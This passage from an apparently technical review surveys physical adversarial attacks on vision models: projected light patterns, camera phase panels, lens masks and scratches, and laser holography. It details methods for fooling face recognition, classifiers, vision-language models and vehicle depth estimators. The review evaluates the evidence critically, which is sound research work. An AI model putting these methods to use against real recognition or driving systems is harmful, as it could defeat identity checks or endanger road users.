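In a scene with a bucket, the two-step method's digital attack put part of its change in the bucket's shadow, where no projector light could reach. The method's second network also produced a blurred pattern that left dark marks on the bucket. SPAA avoids changes the projector can't make because it adjusts only the projector's input and uses PCNet to predict the result.

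In untargeted attacks, SPAA at d = 5 and the two-step method succeeded equally often, on 11 of 13 scenes against Inception v3 and on all 13 against the other two classifiers. The lit square, a useful control, succeeded on one to three scenes, depending on the classifier. This suggests that a patch of extra light alone seldom fools these classifiers.

These figures do not show whether a learned simulator beats OPAD's measured formula. SPAA predates OPAD, so Huang and Ling could not include OPAD in their tests, and the later tests in *VIPA* also omit it. The OPAD trials used different objects and target labels.

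Huang and Ling acknowledge that the simulated photographs visibly differ from the real ones and that the attack is sensitive to changes in the surrounding light. PCNet also learns the scene from a single camera position, and the attacker builds each pattern against a single classifier.

### Other viewpoints and unseen classifiers

In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept PCNet but computed each pattern against three classifiers at once. They also concentrated the change on the parts of the image that most influenced the classifiers' decisions, because light on the background can leave the view when the camera moves. They tested ten objects with seven camera settings: the original, turns of 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and two changes of focal length.

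Averaged over four thresholds, CAPAA's untargeted attacks succeeded 82.0% of the time and SPAA's 64.7%. CAPAA also scored 82.0% without its concentration step, so the gain came from attacking the classifiers jointly. The comparison puts SPAA at a disadvantage because the scoring formula includes every pattern's result on every classifier. The published percentages fit 630 trials for SPAA and 210 for CAPAA, so two-thirds of SPAA's trials appear to be on classifiers its patterns were not designed for.

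The more informative test ran the attacks on four classifiers that neither method had used to compute its patterns. The attacks were again untargeted, with the same objects and camera settings.

| Unseen classifier | SPAA | CAPAA |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| Swin Transformer-Base | 26.7% | 29.3% |

Joint computation therefore helps greatly against the classifiers it includes, but adds only two to four points against others. The success rates are lowest against Swin, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes how they relate. When Li and colleagues added a different transformer, ViT-Base-16, to the classifiers under attack, CAPAA fooled it in three of four attempts on a teddy bear from the original camera position. Across several positions, the success rate never exceeded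 20%.

The rates for unseen classifiers may also include ordinary mistakes. A classifier can mislabel an object seen from an odd angle without any attack, and the tables do not include an error rate under plain grey light. The rates are therefore best read as upper estimates of the patterns' effect. They also do not cover targeted attacks on unseen classifiers, which are probably much harder.

The simulator is the main obstacle to making a pattern work from several viewpoints, because a network trained on photographs from one position cannot predict the view from another. *VIPA* replaces PCNet with a three-dimensional model of the scene made of many small, soft-edged discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. Each disc has a position, orientation, colour and roughness, which software adjusts until the model reproduces real photographs from 18 positions. The attacker can then render the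 scene from all 18 positions at every step of the search for one pattern that works from all of them.

The test used five scenes, 20 new camera positions for each, and three classifiers (Inception v3, ViT and ConvNeXt v2). All three classifiers were also used to compute the patterns, so the test covers new viewpoints but not unseen models.

| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.3% | 7.2% |
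| CAPAA | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| VIPA | 74.9% | 32.0% |

SPAA's targeted rate of 7.2% is far below the 41.5% to 97.7% that Huang and Ling measured, but the new viewpoints may not account for the whole drop, because the scenes, labels and two of the classifiers also differ. Another experiment, on three other scenes, isolates the effect of viewpoint better. Raising the number of positions used to compute the pattern from 1 to 18 increased VIPA's untargeted rate from 50.7% to 90.9% and its targeted rate from 10.2% to 51.5%.

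The untargeted rates have the same weakness as CAPAA's. Each classifier's "correct" label is the one it gives most often across the views under grey light, so any view it already labels differently under that light counts as a success.

The three-dimensional model fails on dark surfaces, such as a basketball with brown and black areas, and on a leafy pot plant whose parts hide one another. If the object moves even slightly, the pattern no longer lines up with it. No method got a teddy bear classified as "sunscreen", which *VIPA* attributes to the two looking very different.

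### Simulating skin and camera processing

A method that needs hundreds of photographs of a still scene does not suit a moving face that has to pass a recognition system in seconds. ProjAttacker, a face-recognition attack, instead builds its simulator largely from published data. *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts.

The first computes the colour of lit skin. In outline, it is

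colour = ∫ (P(λ) + N(λ)) ρ(λ) σ(λ) dλ

where λ is the wavelength, P is the spectrum of the projected light, N is the spectrum of sunlight, ρ is the share of light that skin reflects, and σ is a standard set of curves that convert a spectrum into colour values. Nayar and colleagues used the same kind of sum for screens and walls, but they measured the result on the actual surface. Liu and colleagues take P from the projector's documentation and ρ from a reflectance curve for Asian skin. This saves the attacker from measuring the wearer's face, though the prediction is likely to be worse for other complexions and under indoor lamps.

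The second part imitates the processing inside a camera. Before a camera saves an image, its software adjusts contrast, saturation and colour balance and removes noise, which can weaken a fine pattern. Existing programs that simulate these steps are not differentiable, so Liu and colleagues trained a network to copy one of them, using 2,270 pairs of images. The network also takes six settings, for adjustments such as brightness, colour correction and noise removal, which the attacker can vary during the search to find a pattern that survives the processing in different cameras.

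The search also shifts and rotates the pattern at random to allow for imperfect aim. The finished pattern contains eyebrows, eyes and a nose, which the attacker lines up with the real ones.

Liu and colleagues report that ProjAttacker was effective in both digital and physical tests. They also argue that projected light is well suited to attacking systems with liveness detection, which checks that a real person is present, because it leaves the face uncovered, unlike a mask. The published abstract gives no success rates for either kind of test. In the supplement, they conclude from 50 physical tests that alignment errors are negligible, but do not report how many of those tests fooled the recogniser.

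According to the survey *Face De-Identification*, physical attacks computed without a model of the camera's processing succeed much less often after a realistic capture, and ProjAttacker helps reduce this loss. Hui Wei is an author of both the survey and ProjAttacker, so this assessment is not independent.

### Searching on the real scene

Physics-in-the-loop optimisation is a black-box attack that tests patterns on the real scene instead of in a simulator. The attacker projects each candidate pattern, photographs it and scores the model's output. The photograph already includes the effects of surface colour, room light, lens blur and camera processing, so the attacker doesn't have to model them.

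Nichols and Jasper had used this method to choose five numbers, which set the position and colour of one pixel. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, December 2025) applies it to thousands of numbers. Like the work of Daimo and colleagues, it attacks networks that estimate distance from a single photograph. Robots and vehicles may use such networks to avoid obstacles, so an object that disappears from the depth map is a hazard.

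Kusakabe and colleagues wanted the network to see straight through the object to the background. They recorded the depth map of the scene without the object, and scored each pattern by

f(δ) = Σ |d_est(δ) − d_target|

where δ is the pattern, d_est is the estimated depth at a pixel while the projector shows the pattern, d_target is the depth at that pixel with the object gone, and the sum runs over the object's surface. A lower score means that less of the object remains.

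The search method, sep-CMA-ES, keeps a bell-shaped distribution for each colour value in the pattern, rather than a fixed population of patterns. In every generation, it draws about 30 patterns at random from these distributions, tests them all on the real scene, and moves the centres of the distributions towards the patterns with the best scores. It also widens or narrows each distribution according to what has worked. The "sep" stands for "separable" because the method treats the values as independent of one another, which keeps the computation manageable when there are many of them.

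The number of candidates is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, where n is the number of values in the pattern. The 28 to 32 candidates that Kusakabe and colleagues used therefore correspond to patterns of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 values.

The experiments took place in a 1:12 scale model room. Three of the four used an older depth network by Laina and colleagues.

- **A locker.** After 900 generations, the boundary of the upper part of the locker blurred into the background. More of the locker disappeared than with the search method from Daimo's earlier work, which could only combine a few ready-made local patterns.
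- **The same network, with a computer-graphics simulator.** A pattern designed in simulation made the right half of the locker vanish there, but did much less when projected onto the real model. Searching on the real scene for 800 generations produced a real effect comparable to the simulated one.
- **A gas stove and a sofa.** Daimo's method had struggled with low objects. Here the left half of the stove vanished, and so did almost the whole sofa except for an armrest that the projector did not light.
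- **A newer network, Depth Anything v2 small.** After 1,700 generations, the network placed most of the locker at the distance of the wall behind it, leaving only its edges.

Kusakabe and colleagues report a presence rate of 0.312 for the last experiment. The presence rate compares the object's apparent distance from the background during and before the attack, averaged over the surface. It is 1 if the object is fully present and 0 if it has vanished, so a little under a third of that distance remained.

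The paper reports individual demonstrations on a few models of furniture, with no success rate over repeated attempts. Each search started from full white light, but the paper gives no presence rate for that starting point, so it is unclear how much the pattern adds to simple glare. The locker experiment shows that an attack can lose most of its effect when the simulator is poor. It does not show that trial on the real scene works better than a good simulator, because the simulator it tested used computer graphics rather than a network such as PCNet, which is trained on photographs of the scene.

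Searching on the real scene avoids the need for a simulator but takes many more photographs. With 28 candidates in each of 900 generations, the first locker search needed 25,200, and the search against Depth Anything needed 54,400. SPAA needs about 500 for a scene and can then compute patterns for any number of target labels, but it requires access to the classifier's internals. The physical search needs only the depth maps that the victim model returns. Kusakabe and colleagues acknowledge that the strong light they used is easy to see.

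### Vision-language models

There appears to be no published test of computed projector patterns on the leading vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. The closest experiment is in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, where Zhao, Hu and colleagues used a flashlight to attack older open models with a single coloured triangle of light.

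Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles of its corners. A genetic algorithm, which mixes and randomly alters the best candidates, searches for a triangle that lowers the probability of the correct label and spreads the remaining probability over many wrong labels.

Most of the measurements come from image files into which Zhao and colleagues drew triangles. They tested four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 300 photographs. The accuracy of OpenAI's version fell from 93% to 11%, and that of the other three fell from 97% or 98% to between 23% and 36%. They also showed the altered images to models that answer questions in words. The share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 63% to 6% for one version of BLIP-2.

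The drop for LLaVA is weak evidence that the attack transfers to unfamiliar models, because LLaVA uses the same type of CLIP image encoder that Zhao and colleagues used to compute the triangles. The triangles might affect a model with a different encoder quite differently.

The drawn triangles are half-transparent patches of any colour, so the attacker can also use a dark one to hide bright detail, which a flashlight can't do because it only adds light. For the physical tests, Zhao and colleagues put a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a flashlight and filmed everyday objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. Under the light, models described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink and mistook a backpack for a vase.

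These are selected examples, and the paper gives no overall physical success rate. It reports frame-by-frame success for individual videos, where OpenAI's CLIP was among the harder models to fool, although it was the most vulnerable of the four on image files. Results with light drawn onto image files are therefore a poor guide even to which of these older models real light will fool.

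## Phase modulation inside the camera's optics

A projector casts its pattern on the object, where a person nearby may see it. An attacker who changes the camera's optics alters the image without changing the scene. Kim and colleagues did this with a phase panel and later published the work in *Optics Express* as *Engineering pupil function for optical adversarial attack* (2022).

### From a pattern of delays to a photograph

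Light from one point of the object spreads out until it fills the camera's aperture. The lens bends the light so that its waves all arrive in step at one spot on the sensor, where they add up to a sharp, bright dot. If a panel delays the light that crosses some parts of the aperture, the waves no longer arrive at that spot in step. They add up less strongly there and more strongly nearby, so some of the light lands beside the dot.

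Kim and colleagues describe the aperture by its pupil function:

H(u) = exp(jφ(u)) where |u| < R, and 0 elsewhere

Here u is a position in the Fourier plane, R is the radius of the aperture, j is the square root of −1, and φ(u) is the delay at that position in radians, where 2π is a full cycle. The magnitude of exp(jφ) is always 1, so the panel lets all the light through and changes only its timing.

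The Fourier transform of H gives h, the light wave that a single point of the object produces at the sensor. The sensor records only the strength of this wave, so the PSF is

PSF = |h|²

The optics textbook chapter *Image Formation* derives the same relation from the way waves spread. The photograph is then

X = PSF ⊗ X₀

where X₀ is the image that the camera would have formed without the pattern. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution: replace every point of X₀ with a copy of the PSF, scaled to that point's brightness, and add up the copies.

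Adding up brightness in this way is correct for sunlight and ordinary lamps, because the waves from different points of the object have no fixed phase relation. Lecture notes from MIT (2005) call this incoherent imaging. The equation also assumes that every point blurs in the same way, which *Adaptive Optics for Vision Science* calls the isoplanatic assumption. Real lenses meet this assumption only roughly, because their blur usually grows towards the corners of the picture.

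If, for example, the delay ripples smoothly across the aperture between +0.5 and −0.5 radian, the PSF is a bright central dot with fainter copies spaced evenly on either side. The centre keeps about 88% of the light, the nearest copy on each side receives about 6%, and almost nothing goes further out. The photograph looks like a slightly dimmer original with two faint ghosts overlaid. A finer ripple pushes the ghosts further out, and a deeper one makes them brighter. A weak but complicated pattern acts roughly like many such ripples at once, so the attacker can choose, within limits, where many faint ghosts fall.

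### What a phase pattern can and cannot draw

A phase pattern moves light around without adding or removing any. Each pixel of the attacked picture is a weighted average of the pixels around it in the original, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. No pixel can therefore become brighter than the brightest pixel in its neighbourhood, or darker than the darkest. A blank wall stays blank because averaging identical pixels leaves their value unchanged, whereas OPAD's projector could put a faint letter on it.

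Because the PSF is the same across the image, a ghost that helps disguise a dog's ear also appears beside every other bright feature.

The same process can be written in terms of spatial frequency, or fineness of detail. The camera multiplies the contrast of each kind of detail by a factor

T(s) = (1/A) ∫ H(u) H*(u + s) du

where A is the area of the aperture, s is a distance that grows with the fineness of the detail, and H* is H with its delays reversed. Kim and colleagues use the size of this factor, which opticians call the modulation transfer function.

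With laser light, coarse detail passes through the centre of the Fourier plane and fine detail further out. The formula describes ordinary light, where each level of detail depends on pairs of points in the aperture that lie a particular distance s apart. Each pair contributes exp(j(φ(u) − φ(u + s))), so only the difference between its two delays matters, and delaying the whole aperture equally has no effect.

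The sum of the contributions is largest when every pair is in step, as it is when the panel is flat. In an otherwise perfect lens, a phase pattern can therefore weaken detail or shift it sideways, but cannot strengthen it.

Most digital attacks add what looks like random noise, but Kim and colleagues saw that their attacked images kept the texture of the originals. The texture survives because averaging a pixel with its neighbours changes it most where the neighbours differ, so the changes gather along the picture's existing edges and textures.

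TU Delft's *Wavefield aberrations* calls any phase that varies across the pupil an aberration, the term also used for the flaws of an ordinary lens. The attack is in effect an aberration computed for one picture and one classifier.

### The simulated attack on 1,000 images

Every step from φ to the photograph is differentiable, so Kim and colleagues can use gradients to look for the pattern that solves

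minimise over φ: λ‖X_φ − X‖₂ − l(y, f(X_φ))

where X_φ is the attacked image, X the unattacked one, f the classifier, y the correct label and l the classifier's loss. The attack is white-box and untargeted. The weight λ starts at 0.01 and falls tenfold each time 150 steps leave the label correct, down to a minimum of one millionth.

This procedure puts no fixed limit on the size of the change. If the attack fails on an image, the procedure lowers λ until the penalty for distortion is almost zero. The attack still failed on many images. On the classifier VGG16, accuracy was down to 27.0% at a λ of 0.0001, and lowering λ another hundredfold reduced it only to 26.0%. Either a better search would have found patterns that work on the remaining images, or no blur of this kind fools the classifier on them.

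The test images came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and cover the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers. The table gives the share of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | No attack | Random phase pattern | Pattern computed for this classifier | Patterns computed for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89.6% | 89.4% | 33.4% | 85.1% and 86.2% |
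| VGG16 | 84.0% | 82.8% | 26.0% | 79.2% and 78.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 32.3% | 84.0% and 82.3% |

The attack changed between 62% and 69% of the correct labels to incorrect ones. The random patterns are a good control because Kim and colleagues set their strength so that the images had an average PSNR of 33.12 dB, about the same as the attacked images. The random patterns lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the errors come from the design of the attack pattern and not from blur alone.

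A pattern computed for one classifier lowered the accuracy of the others by only 2 to 6 points. That is somewhat more than a random pattern achieves, but far too little for an attacker who does not know which model the victim uses. The stopping rule may be partly responsible, because it ends the search as soon as one classifier errs, leaving the image just past that classifier's decision boundary. A stronger pattern might transfer better, but it would change the image more visibly.

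The three classifiers also gave different wrong labels. Under the patterns computed for each model, they labelled the same starfish as a honeycomb, a flatworm and a mask. The patterns were more alike, since all three looked like waves for the starfish and grainy for a cabbage butterfly. The picture's detail thus seems to shape the pattern's general appearance, because it determines what there is to blur.

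The images changed mostly in the red channel when the attack targeted ResNet50 and mostly in the green channel when it targeted MobileNetV3. This doesn't fit the single PSF in the equation, because if all three colours blurred alike, a given picture would tend to change most in the same channel whichever classifier was attacked. Kim and colleagues do not explain how their simulation handles colour. A real panel with one fixed pattern could not treat the channels independently, because the same delay in nanometres is a larger fraction of a cycle for blue light than for red.

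### Ten real objects and three ordinary aberrations

For the physical test, Kim and colleagues placed objects 100 to 120 cm in front of the lens. They used ten objects from ImageNet classes: a bath towel, a computer keyboard, a lighter, a paintbrush, a ping-pong ball, a plate rack, a ruler, a screwdriver, a syringe and a roll of toilet tissue. They left out the MobileNetV3 classifier, which did relatively poorly on the real objects even without an attack.

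Kim and colleagues also used the panel to reproduce three common lens faults for comparison. Defocus blurs detail equally in every direction. Astigmatism focuses lines in one direction at a different distance than perpendicular lines. Spherical aberration focuses light passing through the rim of the lens at a different distance than light passing through its centre. They adjusted the strength of each fault until the images had about the same SSIM as the attacked ones, between 0.935 and 0.940.

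| Pattern on the panel | ResNet50, objects correct | VGG16, objects correct | Average PSNR, ResNet50 | Average PSNR, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | – | – |
| Computed attack | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 33.36 dB | 34.31 dB |
| Spherical aberration | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 35.81 dB | 35.38 dB |
| Defocus | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 36.03 dB | 35.37 dB |
| Astigmatism | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 36.11 dB | 35.29 dB |

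Matching the attack and the lens faults on SSIM slightly favours the attack. For ResNet50, the PSNR figures correspond to a typical pixel error of about 5.5 grey levels for the attack and 4 for the lens faults, a difference of about a third. For VGG16 the difference is smaller, around 12%. Random patterns had little effect in simulation, so differences of this size could hardly account for the drop from ten correct labels to none.

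The delays involved are tiny. The attack patterns stayed within about ±0.5 radian, while the lens faults needed about ±3 radians to reach the same SSIM. To convert radians to distance, divide by 2π and multiply by the wavelength. For green light at 550 nanometres (nm), this gives

0.5 / 2π × 550 nm ≈ 44 nm

or 0.08 of a wavelength. The lens faults ran to about 263 nm, nearly half a wavelength.

Other studies simulate larger aberrations than that. *Does AI Understand Imaging?* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that restore damaged images, simulates spherical aberration at strengths from 0.1 to 1.5 wavelengths, also at 550 nm. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) simulates the blur from car windshields with strengths of up to one wavelength in either direction. Both papers state strength as a Zernike coefficient, which measures how much of one standard aberration shape is present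 and is not quite the same as the largest delay. The comparison is therefore approximate, but it puts the attack at or below the weakest setting in the benchmark.

A small phase delay from a computed pattern can disrupt a classifier more than a larger delay from defocus because the two spread light differently. The delay from defocus varies smoothly across the aperture and produces a compact blur, similar to that in the many slightly unsharp photographs used to train classifiers. The computed pattern can send light to whatever distances and directions most disrupt a particular classifier's output for a particular image.

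Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. In the simulation on 1,000 images, the success rate for ResNet50 was 63%. At that rate, ten successes in ten attempts would happen only about 1% of the time, so the ten objects were probably easier to attack than the average picture in the benchmark. Low starting confidence may have helped. In one example, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of only 30.7% before any change. Spherical aberration lowered that to 26.6%, but the label stayed correct.

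The simulated and physical attacks agreed well where Kim and colleagues show both. The paintbrush was classified as a "mortar" both in simulation and on the optical bench. A larger physical comparison with lens faults could use the 40 blur kernels from *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023), which are built from eight Zernike shapes and matched in severity to ordinary defocus.

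### A black-box search with simple shapes

Because patterns transfer poorly between classifiers, the obvious option for an attacker without access to the model's internals is to test patterns on the target itself. Hodes, Blose and Kane at Penn State developed a method for doing this in *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* (2024). They display a simple shape on the panel to delay the light in one region of the Fourier plane, query the classifier, and use the change in its scores to estimate the effect of disturbing that region. They then build the final pattern from the shapes that help the attack.

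Hodes and colleagues varied the size, shape and number of the regions and the strength of the delay. Average efficacy ranged from 32% to 63% across these settings, which also affected how many patterns the panel had to display before the attack succeeded. The method also worked on a smaller dataset, where the classifier could assign fewer wrong labels, and they checked it on a physical set-up. The journal version, *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* (2025), reports the same efficacy range.

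Hodes and colleagues used the same dataset as Kim and colleagues, which makes their results easier to compare. The white-box attack overturned 62% to 69% of correct labels, and the best black-box settings came close to that, which is surprisingly good for a search that uses crude shapes and no gradients. The comparison is only fair if both attacks distorted the images about equally. If the shapes needed stronger delays, part of their success comes from ordinary blur.

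The method is black-box only in a fairly loose sense, because it reads the classifier's logits, the raw scores for every class. These let the attacker tell when a shape has slightly lowered the correct label's score. If a system returned only its final label, the attacker would see no progress until the label changed.

### Who could carry out a phase attack

Kim and colleagues contrast their attack with earlier ones that put a sticker on the lens. They say theirs needs no physical intervention, because the attacker takes over the computer that controls the phase panel. This is true only for equipment that already has such a panel in the path of the light. They name biomedical imaging, holography and optical encryption as fields that use such equipment. Some microscopes, for example, use a phase panel to correct blur from the specimen or a lens.

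Phones, security cameras and cars have no such panel. An attacker would have to open the camera or build a new optical path in front of its sensor, with the panel and several other parts. Someone with that much access could attack the system in simpler ways.

Kim and colleagues computed a separate pattern for every object, so an attacker who controls the panel must also know what the camera is about to photograph, have an image of it, and have time to run the search. These conditions are much easier to meet with a still specimen under a microscope than on a street. Sliding the object sideways should not disrupt the attack, because the blur is the same everywhere and the object's ghosts move with it. Turning the object or bringing it closer, neither of which Kim and colleagues tested, changes the picture that the pattern was computed for.

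An intruder who has taken over a laboratory's computer may be able to edit the image files, and a digital attack can change every pixel independently. Attacking through the optics instead makes sense if the panel's controller is less well protected than the stored images, or if the laboratory checks its files for tampering. An image recorded through a malicious pattern would pass such a check, because nobody altered the file.

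A corrective panel would help hide the attack, because its patterns already change with each specimen and an extra 44 nm of delay is small compared with the corrections a poor lens needs. No one has published a test of the attack on a working microscope or encryption system, so its danger there is still inferred from bench experiments.

### Fixed filters and aperture masks

A fixed alteration to the optics needs no panel, power or computer once it is in place. But it can't adapt to the scene, so the attacker has to find one alteration that works on many pictures.

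The simplest phase modulator is an ordinary lens. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes placing a concave or convex lens on a car's camera to shift the distances that a network estimates from single photographs. Such networks judge distance partly by how large things look, and an extra lens changes the apparent size of everything in view. The attack shifted estimates by 2.7 metres in physical tests, according to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*.

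Zhang and Wang, in *ADVFilter*, propose a filter that bends the picture slightly instead of blurring it. They model it with a thin plate spline, a formula for how a thin metal sheet bends when pushed at a few control points. Each point has four numbers to choose (two for its position, one for how far it moves and one for the direction), so 16 points have 64. They search for a single bend that makes a classifier mislabel every image of one class, penalizing large movements of the points and large changes to the images.

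Zhang and Wang tested the attack on handwritten digits. With 16 points, about 90% of the nines were misclassified. The rate rose with more points up to 36, then levelled off. In their examples, most of each digit hardly moves but the lower right part moves sharply to the right, and they would still call these digits nines.

The result is far from a working filter. Zhang and Wang did not make one, and optics would limit the design. A filter can bend one part of a picture differently from another only if light from the two parts crosses different areas of the filter. Close to the aperture, light from every point of the scene crosses nearly the whole filter, so the filter blurs the whole picture in the same way, as the phase panel does. Zhang and Wang also report no test of how the filter would affect the other nine digits. If it spoiled those too, the camera's owner would soon notice.

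*Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?*, by Boloor, Wu and colleagues, addresses the problem of early discovery with an attack that combines a patterned mask inside the lens with a small printed patch on the object. A dishonest manufacturer or distributor would fit the mask, and the camera would work almost normally until the patch appeared in view.

The mask blocks light in some parts of the aperture, whereas a phase panel delays it. The result is again a blur k whose values are never negative and add up to 1, once the camera's exposure has made up for the lost light. Boloor and colleagues choose k and the patches δ together, by minimising a sum over training images x:

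L(f((x + Mδ) ∗ k), target) + ω · max(L(f(x ∗ k), y) − L(f(x), y), 0)

M confines the patch to a small square, and ∗ is convolution. The left term is small when the patched image receives the wrong label the attacker chose. The right term grows when the mask makes the classifier worse on ordinary images, and the weight ω sets how much that matters.

The table shows their results for three ImageNet classes, with VGG-16 as the classifier and a patch of 20 by 20 pixels.

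| True class → target | Accuracy without the patch, normal lens | Accuracy without the patch, with mask | Attack success, patch alone | Attack success, patch and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → cat | 65% | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Cat → dog | 65% | 58% | 22% | 32% |
| Cat → truck | 72% | 63% | 26% | 46% |
| Truck → cat | 72% | 70% | 28% | 35% |
| Truck → dog | 84% | 75% | 6% | 17% |
| Dog → truck | 84% | 76% | 42% | 68% |

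On average, the mask raised the success rate from 31% to 44% and lowered accuracy on unpatched images from 74% to 67%. It helped most when the patch had to make an animal be classified as a truck. On 49 random pairs of classes, the typical gain was nearly 10%. The mask therefore aids a patch attack but could not replace the patch. A careful buyer could also detect the loss of up to nine points on unpatched images by testing the camera.

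These masks carried over to other classifiers much better than the phase patterns did. Boloor and colleagues computed masks on ResNet50 and found they still helped against VGG16 and Inception v3. Training on two classifiers at once raised the success rate by another 6.47%. One mask has to work for many images and patches, which may favour blurs that disturb classifiers in general.

All of these results come from simulation. Boloor and colleagues allowed for manufacturing tolerances, sensor noise and changes in focus, and note that others have fitted patterned masks to ordinary cameras. But a mask shapes the blur only of objects that are out of focus. In their model, the blur's width is proportional to (d − f)/f, where d is the distance to the object and f is the distance at which the camera is focused, so the mask has no effect on an object in perfect focus. They trained the masks to tolerate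 widths from 85% to 115% of the intended width, so the attack would suit a camera that stays out of focus by a roughly known amount.

### Scratches that work when light strikes them

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* presents SLASH, an attack that uses scratches on the lens or its protective cover. A scratch scatters a small share of the light that crosses it into a long streak. This streak is too faint to matter for most of a scene, but a headlight is so much brighter than its surroundings that its streak shows up as a visible line. Because a light in the scene triggers the attack, the attacker does not need to be present when it happens.

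The attacker describes each scratch as a straight line:

x cos α + y sin α = b

where α sets its direction and b its distance from the centre of the cover. The streak runs along the line of the scratch as it appears in the picture, and its centre is the point on that line nearest to the light. The camera's focus sets its length, because a scratch so close to the lens is badly out of focus. Two scratches give four numbers to choose. The search tries 100 combinations on a sequence of driving images and keeps the one that most shifts a network's estimate of the distance to a chosen vehicle. It uses CMA-ES, a relative of the method with which Kusakabe and colleagues searched for projector patterns.

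The digital tests used 892 images from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, and three networks that estimate distance from one photograph. The figures below are the average change in a vehicle's estimated distance in night scenes, as a share of its true distance.

| Network | Random scratches | Scratches to bring the vehicle closer | Scratches to push it farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
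| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

Random scratches alone make vehicles look closer on two of the networks and farther away on the third. The attack's largest shifts, 32% closer and 36% farther, are in the same direction as the shifts that random scratches cause on the same networks. Optimisation makes this bias several times larger. It can also reverse the bias, but the reversed shift is under 9% on MonoDepth2 and DCPI-Depth.

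The attacker must scratch the lens before knowing which vehicles the camera will see. On unseen scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the network, the time of day and the direction of the shift. Networks that detect vehicles and place a three-dimensional box around each were harder to mislead, with shifts of at most 8.5%.

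Unlike ADVFilter and the optical trojan, SLASH has been tested on real hardware. Its developers engraved the scratches on acrylic and glass covers, then mounted two cameras together, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one, as a white SUV drove towards them. The effect was strongest when the car was about 20 metres away. In the strongest case, md4all's distance estimate in daylight moved from roughly 20 metres to 26. Across the tests, shifts reached about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 at night.

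Two checks support the claim that the scratches caused this. With the car's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the estimates by only +0.1% for md4all and −1.6% for OVM3D, one of the box detectors. With clean covers on both cameras, the estimates from the two views agreed to within about 1.5% by day but differed at night by 3.3% for md4all and 5.7% for OVM3D, probably because headlights reach two neighbouring cameras at slightly different angles. The night-time figures are therefore uncertain by about these amounts. These tests also used the clean-view estimate in place of the true distance, which nobody measured.

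Scratching a lens can also cause errors in a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. After the SLASH team scratched one lens of a commercial model, the camera reported that a surface 21 metres away was only 2 metres away.

SLASH is easier to carry out than a phase attack. The attacker needs a few minutes alone with the camera, its approximate specifications and a similar network to practise on, but no access to the victim's software. However, the attacker has less control, because the scratches act only when a bright light falls in the right part of the view, and only over a limited range of distances and angles. At night, with headlights pointing straight at the camera, OVM3D detected the car in none of the images from the scratched camera because glare washed it out, so the attack had no estimate to shift.

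## Attacks that use laser light

The phase panel in Kim and colleagues' camera could only blur the picture, because ordinary light from different points of an object adds up as brightness. Laser light is coherent, which means that waves in different parts of the beam keep a fixed phase relation and can cancel or reinforce one another. A phase panel in a laser beam can therefore project a picture.

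If a lens follows the panel, the brightness at point x of the lens's focal plane is

I(x) = |F{A(u) exp(jφ(u))}|²

where A is the strength of the beam at position u on the panel, φ is the delay that the panel adds there, and F is the Fourier transform. Without the lens, the same pattern forms at a distance. This is the formula for the PSF inside a camera, but a laser beam acts like a single point of light, so one PSF makes up the whole picture.

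The simplest phase pattern is a ramp, a delay that grows steadily from one edge of the panel to the other. It tilts the beam as a prism would, which moves the spot sideways. A mixture of ramps produces several spots. In this technique, called holographic projection, the panel delays light without blocking it, so most of the beam's power can go into those spots. An ordinary projector that lights ten pixels out of a million wastes nearly all of its light. Holographic projection therefore suits an attacker who wants a few bright spots.

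### The Gerchberg-Saxton algorithm

The attacker knows the brightness that the picture should have and needs the delays that will produce it. The usual method is the Gerchberg-Saxton algorithm, from 1972. It starts with random delays on the panel and repeats four steps:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to the light wave at the panel, which gives the wave where the picture will form.
2. Keep the phase of that wave at every point, but replace its strength with the square root of the wanted brightness.
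3. Apply the inverse transform to get back to the panel.
4. Keep the phase at every panel pixel, but replace the strength with that of the actual laser beam. Round each phase to the nearest value that the panel can produce.

The phases left after the last round go onto the panel.

Step 4 undoes part of what step 2 corrected, and usually no phase pattern satisfies both. A picture of two equal spots shows why. The ideal wave at the panel is the sum of two opposite ramps:

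exp(jau) + exp(−jau) = 2 cos(au)

where a sets the distance between the spots. The strength of this wave varies between 2 and 0 across the panel, so the panel would have to darken parts of an even beam. A phase panel can't do that. If the attacker keeps only the phase of the ideal wave, the panel shows stripes that alternate between no delay and half a cycle. About 81% of the light then reaches the two spots and 9% goes to a fainter pair three times as far from the centre, with the rest further out.

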